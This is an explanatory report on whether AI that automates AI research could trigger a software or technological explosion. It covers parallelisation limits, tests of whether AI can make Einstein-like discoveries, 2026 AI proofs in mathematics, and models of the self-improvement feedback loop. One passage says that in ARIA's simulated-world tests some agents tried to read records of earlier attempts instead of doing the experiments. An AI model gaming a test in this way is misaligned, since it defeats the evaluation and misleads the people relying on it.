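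They expect a far larger increase. In their conservative scenario, a lack of electrical power stops training runs from growing, and AI doesn't set off a cycle of self-improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in ten years, which by their equation yields more than 300 years of progress. They accept that experiments and equipment would hold research back, and they allow for this by raising the required increase in effort tenfold, to 10,000-fold, though the size of that allowance is assumed rather than measured. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

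Their result depends surprisingly little on λ. If λ is 0.5, and β falls in proportion so that the equation still reproduces past growth, the conservative scenario yields about 240 years of progress in the decade. If λ is 0.25, it still yields almost a century, before any allowance for experiments. But the result does depend on λ staying constant while research effort grows ten millionfold. Nobody has observed growth close to that, since the evidence for λ comes from a period in which effort grew about twentyfold.

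### When more researchers stop helping

Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that no constant λ can be right over such a range. A factory owner who doubles all the workers and machines can always make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. This doesn't hold for research, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results.

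The usual formula allows for some waste, but it sets no limit on speed. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Yet with λ at 0.75, the formula implies that about two million times as many engineers would do a year's work in ten minutes. A smaller λ only raises the number of engineers required.

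Trammell therefore adds a parallelisation limit, a point beyond which more researchers working at once add little. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the raw supply of researchers and the amount that current methods can use. Better tools can raise this limit. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more of them. But raising the limit also takes research, some of which has to happen in sequence.

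For example, suppose that a field could make use of 1,000 times its present number of researchers, and that better methods double this capacity every year. If the supply of copies grows 25-fold a year, it overtakes the capacity in the third year. From then on, effective effort only doubles each year, however many more copies the field receives. That is much slower than 25-fold growth, but still about what MacAskill and Moorhouse need for a century of progress in a decade. So their forecast requires the world to be able to use about 1,000 times today's research effort by the end of the decade, or 10,000 times with their allowance for experiments, rather than ten million times.

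The number of researchers who can usefully work together may have a higher limit for automated researchers than for people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records of experiments. Trammell thinks the change from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump in this limit. He objects only that the limit would still be finite, and a fast-growing population of copies may eventually reach it.

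He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. If methods of dividing the work improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the limit never matters and the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly than that supply grows, but faster than frontier technology improves, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once rather than make it rise indefinitely.

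This also weakens the usual argument from past data. Researchers have tried to predict whether AI that improves AI would set off an explosion by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. In Trammell's model, there is still no explosion if software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, but faster improvement no longer shows that there would be one, because past research may never have come near the limit. He believes a shortage of researchers has usually been the more important constraint.

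Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied where the limit lies. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same fixed time to work on it. Researchers could then find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination software.

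## Can AI make the kind of discovery that Einstein made?

The estimates based on millions of copies assume that a copied mind can both find new questions and answer the ones people give it. Suppose researchers in a field spend nine-tenths of their time answering questions and one-tenth choosing which to ask. If AI answered the questions instantly but people still chose them, the field would advance at most ten times as fast, no matter how many copies ran.

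Solving a stated problem means finding an answer that others can recognise as right, such as a proof of a known conjecture. Choosing a good problem means judging which open questions are worth the effort. Forming a new concept means changing the terms in which people ask questions, as Einstein did when he made time depend on the observer's motion. By December 2026, AI had solved several famous stated problems. There was much less evidence that it could choose good problems, and nobody had confirmed that it had formed a concept like Einstein's.

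### The good student

Wolf's objection to the "country of Einsteins" starts from his own schooling. He always got top marks and could predict the exam questions. But as a doctoral student, he found he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations on known theories. He concludes that a genius isn't simply a better version of a good student. Copernicus proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun when everything he had been taught put the Earth at the centre. Biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for decades before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes.

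Wolf thinks AI companies are building good students. They measure progress with tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Unless training changes, he expects them to produce "yes-men on servers" that fill the gaps between things people have already worked out. He makes the same criticism of move 37, the surprising move with which DeepMind's AlphaGo program impressed Go experts, because the rules of Go already defined the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that he contrasted the move with the harder task of inventing a game like Go.

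Wolf also predicted that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but he said this wouldn't count as a paradigm shift. To meet his standard, a mathematical result would have to connect unrelated fields in a way that opens up a new area of research.

His anecdotes prove little. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the university in Zurich, but Einstein was 16 at the time, about two years younger than usual. The argument about training is stronger, but it depends on where the reward comes from. If people reward a model for pleasing them, it may well learn to agree with them. But following the textbook earns a model nothing extra when software rewards it for a correct proof. However, that kind of reward only works once someone has stated the problem.

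### Does most progress need an Einstein?

Wolf thinks paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year and account for most of a century's scientific progress. If so, copies of an AI that is like a good student would speed up only the less important part of that progress. But Hanson noted that no single invention visibly accelerated world growth between 1950 and 2003, which suggests that smaller improvements matter a great deal.

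Smaller improvements depend on earlier concepts. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions and devices, new laws and equations, and new mathematical frameworks. Its examples include the transistor, the band theory of semiconductors, and the mathematics of quantum mechanics. The transistor relied on band theory, which relied on quantum mechanics. But the transistor came about two decades after quantum mechanics, so technology can advance for some time on existing concepts. If research ran ten times faster, it might use them up sooner.

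Another reply is that search and broad knowledge could replace much of the insight. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads scientific work at Google DeepMind, argues that many of the hardest scientific problems are fundamentally problems of search and reasoning. He adds that AI can draw on both genomics and high-energy physics, while almost no one is an expert in both. His team's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable enough to be promising. The team called this 800 years' worth of progress.

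That estimate counts predictions. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, report that outside researchers had synthesised 736 of the crystals. They agree that AI excels within well-defined problems, but they say it can't yet identify which questions matter or recognise a result that challenges the existing framework. Kohli's account partly supports them. Before the search begins, people on his team choose "root node" problems, whose solution would make many other discoveries possible.

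### What made Einstein's step difficult

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, tries to pinpoint what language models lack. He distinguishes deduction, which derives consequences from rules, and induction, which generalises from examples, from abduction, which proposes an explanation for something surprising. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can manage ordinary abduction, as when a doctor matches symptoms to a known disease. He thinks a model could probably derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from Einstein's assumptions, but he doubts that it could have come up with them. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives a similar example, Max Planck's assumption that energy is exchanged in discrete amounts, which had no place in classical mechanics.

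Zahavy's reason is that models learn by reducing errors, and Einstein had almost no error to reduce. Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly every observation. The known exception was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had attributed it to an unseen planet, and Zahavy argues that an error-reducing system would have done the same.

But a theory can fit the data and still contradict another theory. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A program that compared the two could have found the contradiction without new observations. Finding it would take only deduction, which Zahavy concedes that machines can do, but resolving it took a new idea about gravity.

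### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for this ability. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he told an AI conference in New Delhi that developers should train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this "would be AGI", or artificial general intelligence. By May he was describing a version based on special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, with training texts written before 1905. He said current systems "clearly can't" pass it, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*.

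*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version that covers other known breakthroughs. The system could request experiments, and the examiners would supply results only for those that were possible at the time of the breakthrough.

The cut-off date matters a great deal. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so a system trained on texts up to 1911 could read the assumption that Zahavy considers the difficult leap. It would still have to find the equations, which took Einstein years, but the test would measure something closer to derivation.

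A cut-off just before 1905 leaves out Einstein's papers but includes much of the mathematics. By then, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had explained why experiments failed to detect the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes his proposal that objects shorten as they move through the ether, cancelling the expected signal. Einstein instead explained the results by changing the concepts of space and time. A system that only reproduced Lorentz's equations would fit the data without making Einstein's discovery, so the examiners would have to judge its explanation as well as its equations.

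*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why such a test doesn't work on ordinary models. In one experiment, a fairly small language model had to say which of two rival explanations was the reinterpretation in each of five episodes, including Einstein against Lorentz and two that the researchers had constructed. With the original names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. After the researchers renamed every variable, it was right in 48%, compared with 50% for guessing. It still chose correctly every time for relativity, but only because the characteristic formula made the episode recognizable.

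Developers have therefore begun to train models on old texts alone. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that it failed to discover relativity or quantum physics. Alec Radford, the researcher whom Aschenbrenner imagined copying 100 million times, helped lead work on a larger model, Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters according to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*. Because its training texts run to the end of 1930, they can include accounts of relativity, so a fair test would have to use discoveries made after that date.

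Hla's result is only weak evidence of what better systems could do. Leading models are far larger and train on trillions of tokens, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1900 to train one of comparable ability. Even a failure by a much stronger model would be hard to interpret, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity. A model that failed this test could still be a very productive researcher.

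A pass would be more informative, provided that nobody gave the AI hints. Examiners know which experiments turned out to matter, and if they supply only those, they have already chosen the question. Repeated attempts would also make a pass less informative. If a million copies each propose a theory and one proposes relativity, the examiners can recognise it because they know the answer, but researchers facing an unsolved problem would have to pick the right theory out of a million.

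ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden, invented rules rather than using historical texts. The agents have to work out the rules through experiments, and ARIA counts the best of three runs in each world. In early runs, some agents tried to read records of previous attempts instead. A model can't remember the answer because the rules are invented, but the test's designers still choose the question it has to answer.

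### Solving stated problems

AI's clearest successes are in mathematics, where software can check proofs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. A model can therefore generate thousands of flawed arguments before one passes, and mathematicians need to trust only that one.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a quick succession of AI results in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Another 706 results came out together in October.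 Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* reports that mathematicians were scrambling to assess whether these were correct and significant.

Google DeepMind's systems also solved nine of Erdős's open problems, two of which had gone unsolved for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). That work combined language models with Lean too.

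A Lean proof guarantees only what is in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thought the code contained a solution. On 26 October, OpenAI said it had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists considered it, so outsiders couldn't judge the claim.

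The best-checked of the famous results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs and confirmed that the code stated the right hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

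In October, 35 days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested a date of perhaps 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, collects this and other forecasts that turned out to be much too late.

AI also does well on clearly stated physics problems. Researchers from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong, and found only 12 genuine physics errors. Many of the other answers were marked wrong because the question or the grading was flawed. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But he says in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* that interesting physics starts with something confusing, and that it isn't yet clear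 whether AI can carry out research from beginning to end.

A result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, shows how much people can contribute before the AI starts work. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) recounts how Andrew Strominger chose a problem that his collaborators had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. One OpenAI model proposed the answer, and another proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

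### Choosing the question

The most suggestive evidence of AI choosing its own direction comes from an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it, and left the mathematical decisions to the model. Its first 650 ideas all failed. In a second session, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and made progress on a related question.

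The Riemann hypothesis requires all the relevant zeros of a certain function to lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining existing results in a new way. This is evidence against Wolf's 2025 claim that language models hadn't produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts.

But improving that percentage was already a standard goal in the field, so Claude didn't have to recognise the importance of a new question. It is also unclear how much of the decision to change direction was Claude's. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product, while Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* describes the human and AI team as turning to a more realistic objective.

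People chose the problems in other prominent cases. In July, Alpöge used another Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra. The reference list in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) credits Akhil Mathew with suggesting the problem.

Credit can be harder to divide in laboratory sciences. Channing and Ghosh warn that headlines about an "AI scientist" obscure the people who prepared the data, ran the experiments and supplied the expertise. If a laboratory studied an enzyme for years and a model then used its findings to work out what the enzyme does, people would have done much of the groundwork.

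When a task has no automatic check, AI may fail at it even if people supply the question. Buntz reported that in July AI agents were still failing at open-ended research. One possible reason is that AI is better at writing working code and running experiments than at judging what would make a convincing contribution.

In one trial, a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then let them choose a topic and write a draft together. They finished within hours, but people needed weeks to check the calculations. In Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, the physicist Suvrat Raju says current models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth studying. Although the models in the trial chose their own topic, that doesn't show they can choose well.

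### Forming a new concept

Shalyt and colleagues' table of discoveries lists AI examples of new solutions and new equations, but has only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks. The most promising candidate for an example of a new framework is now the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came after their paper appeared in July. Tao had said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

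James Maynard of the University of Oxford thinks it is too early to tell how much of Alpöge and Claude's proof is new theory and how much uses existing techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. His colleague Jonathan Keating had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but at first glance he thought Alpöge and Claude had used "completely different ingredients".

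Any new concept may also be partly Alpöge's. He chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and guided the work towards a similar situation for the full problem. Claude then supplied key steps that he hadn't mastered. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

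In physics, a new concept also has to pass observational tests. On 25 November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted 83 pages setting out an approach to quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining general relativity with quantum mechanics. He had worked extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that even a consistent theory that agrees with all existing data may be false. General relativity accounted for the known drift in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted to test a new prediction, which they did in 1919 by measuring the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

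People may find concepts in AI proofs that aren't apparent at first. After Claude raised the bound on the zeros, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed its result by a more intuitive method and then went further. If every AI proof needs this kind of work before anyone can build on it, human understanding will limit the pace of discovery. Shalyt and colleagues say AI agents might instead share new mathematics with one another without being able to explain it to people. Discovery could then continue without waiting for human understanding, but people might struggle to recognise important discoveries.

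## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating, and when does it fade?

Software that gets more work out of each chip lets an AI company run more automated researchers on the chips it already has, and they can look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Since doubling software efficiency doubles the automated workforce, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows if it takes more than twice as much.

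### From Jones's equation to the threshold

Most models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is now the efficiency of AI software, or how much research a given chip can do. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. λ (for duplicated work) and β (for ideas getting harder to find) mean the same as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, which is this one with both sides divided by A.

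If the number of researchers stays the same, the feedback exponent is 1 − β. That is below 1, so progress fades unless someone keeps adding researchers.

Once AI does all the research, better software adds them. Ord writes the labour supply as L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

So p = 1 + λ − β, even if the company never buys another chip. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

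| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback exponent p | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 13% shorter | 7% longer |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 12 months |

In the first case, A would reach infinity after 3.9 years. The two cases differ only in how much the researchers get in each other's way, so a limit on how much research can be done in parallel could turn the first case into the second as the number of copies grew.

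In this model, the copies become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates from the history of software

Nobody has good separate measurements of λ and β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson do without them in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort on it doubles. Tadepalli shows that r equals λ/β in Jones's equation, so r crosses 1 exactly where p does. Its values are 1.5 and 0.75 in the two cases above.

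How strongly growth would accelerate depends on both r and β, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). If r is 1.5, p is 1.2 when β is 0.4, but only 1.05 when β is 0.1.

Forethought illustrates the threshold with a simple model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so one researcher needs two months, after which the same hardware runs two researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite after eight months. If the second doubling instead takes six papers, it lasts three months, and if the number of papers keeps tripling, the third lasts four and a half.

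The quantity r is useful because researchers can estimate it from past research, when people did the work. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – |
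| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Language models (mainly cost of running them) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

The central estimates in the first five rows come from Epoch AI's analyses, as reported by Forethought. The range for chess and the first estimate for language models come from Tadepalli's comparison of published figures, which credits the language model estimate to Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last row is Tadepalli's own estimate.

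Most of the central estimates are above 1, but three of the four ranges extend below it. The underlying measurements are also imperfect. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, which would be misleading if their average ability had changed. It also measured the computing power needed to train a system. Reducing that amount doesn't directly increase the number of copies a company can run, so Tadepalli relies mainly on the cost of running language models. He estimates that efficiency in running them has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff almost as much.

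Forethought's own best guess for r is higher, about 1 to 4. It includes a factor of up to two for techniques that add to the gains from better training, such as software that lets a model use tools, and plausibly another factor of two for new capabilities. Both factors are reasonable guesses rather than measurements. Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and the question is what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

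Even a fading loop could be fast at first. If automation had already cut the first doubling to one month and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings would make software about 30 times as good in ten months. If r were 3, the last four would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Both calculations assume that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

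### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Jones's equation implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Greater efficiency increases the amount of AI labour available for those tasks, while greater capability increases the share of research tasks that AI can do.

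Tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, a field could advance at most ten times as fast, assuming that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, which allows some substitution, the maximum is about 370 times as fast. In either case, acceleration eventually stops unless AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks.

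Greater capability alone isn't enough for lasting acceleration either. If the same chips have to do more kinds of work and efficiency doesn't improve, less AI labour is available for each kind. Efficiency and capability must each improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, with the same threshold of 1. For capability, he gets 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. To estimate how quickly AI is taking over research, he uses the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This method assumes longer tasks are harder. But choosing which question to study may take a person an hour and still be beyond an AI system that can complete a day's worth of programming, so the true return could be lower.

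The return for efficiency, 1.07 in the table above, means that doubling the total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when 2 times would be just enough to keep growth steady. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The 49% mainly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, on which existing estimates differ by a factor of about ten. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

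### How much each gain in capability would have to help

These estimates describe how software responds to research effort, but not how much today's AI adds to that effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much AI would have to add. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

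Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is the same ratio of growth rates as r. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so this number is 1. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. In their data, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. The third is how much one extra point of capability adds to research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

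They find that each point must add at least 15% to research effort to keep progress from slowing. Over 4.5 points, gains of slightly more than 15% compound to double research effort. With a return of 1, doubled effort is just enough to complete the next doubling of efficiency in the same time as the last. If each point adds more, the next doubling arrives sooner.

To estimate the current gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI hardly helped research at the time of that earlier release. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though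 it appears to be getting stronger.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. The authors consider the engineers' fourfold estimate very likely an exaggeration, and research speeds up less than the engineers do, because it also needs computing power. In addition, the survey comes from a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

But an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% a point, but the recent gain would be 19%, well above the threshold.

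The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of annual progress in algorithms that range from 2.5-fold at the frontier to tenfold when they cover the whole process of building a model. With the other assumptions unchanged, the tenfold figure lowers the threshold to 7%, which the current estimate already exceeds, and the 2.5-fold figure raises it to 18%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean a lower return to research and so a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

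A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI could improve only one, the total would only halve even if that process came to need no computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect the early gains to be largest where software can easily check whether a change has worked. Checking is easier for a faster way of running a model than for a new design.

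### Would the researchers run out of experiments?

Aschenbrenner expected AI progress to speed up only about tenfold, mainly because computing power for experiments would be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. Tadepalli's model doesn't include this limit, so a shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion even if both of his conditions held.

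How much a limited supply of chips slows AI research depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is low when each input is of little use without the other. In a hypothetical example, researchers and experiments contribute equally at first, and then the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold with no new chips to run experiments on. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 270-fold. If it is 0.5, output doesn't quite double.

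In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far researchers can substitute for computing power, using changes in the price of computing power relative to labour. According to Tadepalli, their results range from no substitution to enough for researchers to make up for scarce computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

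Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments, and it still does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. It could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

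Forethought's main reply to the objection is that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If an efficiency gain lets the same chips run 1,000 times as many researchers and 1,000 times as many experiments, the ratio between them stays the same. In the invented example, research output then rises 1,000-fold whatever the elasticity.

This works only if small experiments remain useful. A company may use every efficiency gain to build a more powerful model rather than a cheaper one. If its researchers then need experiments almost as large as that model, they can't run more of them than before. But Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also find mistakes before an experiment began, stop it once the result was clear,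 and shift to work that takes less computing power, such as improving the instructions a model receives.

However, some improvements help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues report a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals the computing power used for training multiplied by either that computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing power, raising the quality of the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving the algorithms further has no effect until the company gets more chips.

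If real AI systems are even partly like this, past progress overstates what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware, and small experiments are a poor guide to large models. Forethought allows for this by halving its estimate of r. But nobody has measured how large the cut should be, and a cut of slightly more than half would put even Tadepalli's highest plausible return for efficiency close to the threshold.

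*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists shortages of data and chips as possible limits on software progress. Cunningham and colleagues think choosing better text for the main stage of training may bring only a one-time gain, but AI systems could help create new material for later training.

### How quickly the loop can turn

An improvement doesn't help with the next one until someone puts it to use. For the most powerful models, this can mean a training run lasting several months. Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten these runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. As long as each run could be shorter than the last, retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

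Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long an improvement takes to go once around the feedback loop, and argues that models of self-improving AI have neglected it. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every improvement, however small, immediately speeds up the search for the next one. If p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at time 1. If each generation instead lasts one unit of time and the gain arrives only at the end, A is 2 at time 1, then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million over the next four generations. A eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period.

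Singular growth therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. This happens if each generation takes half as long as the one before. But if the second, third and fourth generations take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time still grows without limit.

Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software that gives it access to tools within seconds, but that software is a tiny part of what makes it a good researcher, so the gains would soon run out. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the current technology for printing chips could take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also identifies the length of the development cycle as a limit on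 acceleration once research is very fast.

A minimum generation time would still allow dramatic growth. Suppose each generation makes AI 50% more capable, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of a month. Growth would accelerate for about nine years. It would then become exponential again, but at 12 generations a year, AI would become about 130 times as capable every year. Ord considers a path of this kind quite plausible.

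### When better AI pays for more chips

The analysis so far has held the amount of hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software. In practice, a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips, and AI can help design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several areas of research that make one another more productive, in an economy that invests part of its output in further research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

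Cunningham and colleagues state the condition exactly using a grid of numbers, with a row and a column for each input that can accumulate, such as software or computing power. Each number is the percentage by which one input would grow faster, in absolute terms, if another were 1% larger. Growth accelerates when the grid's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1.

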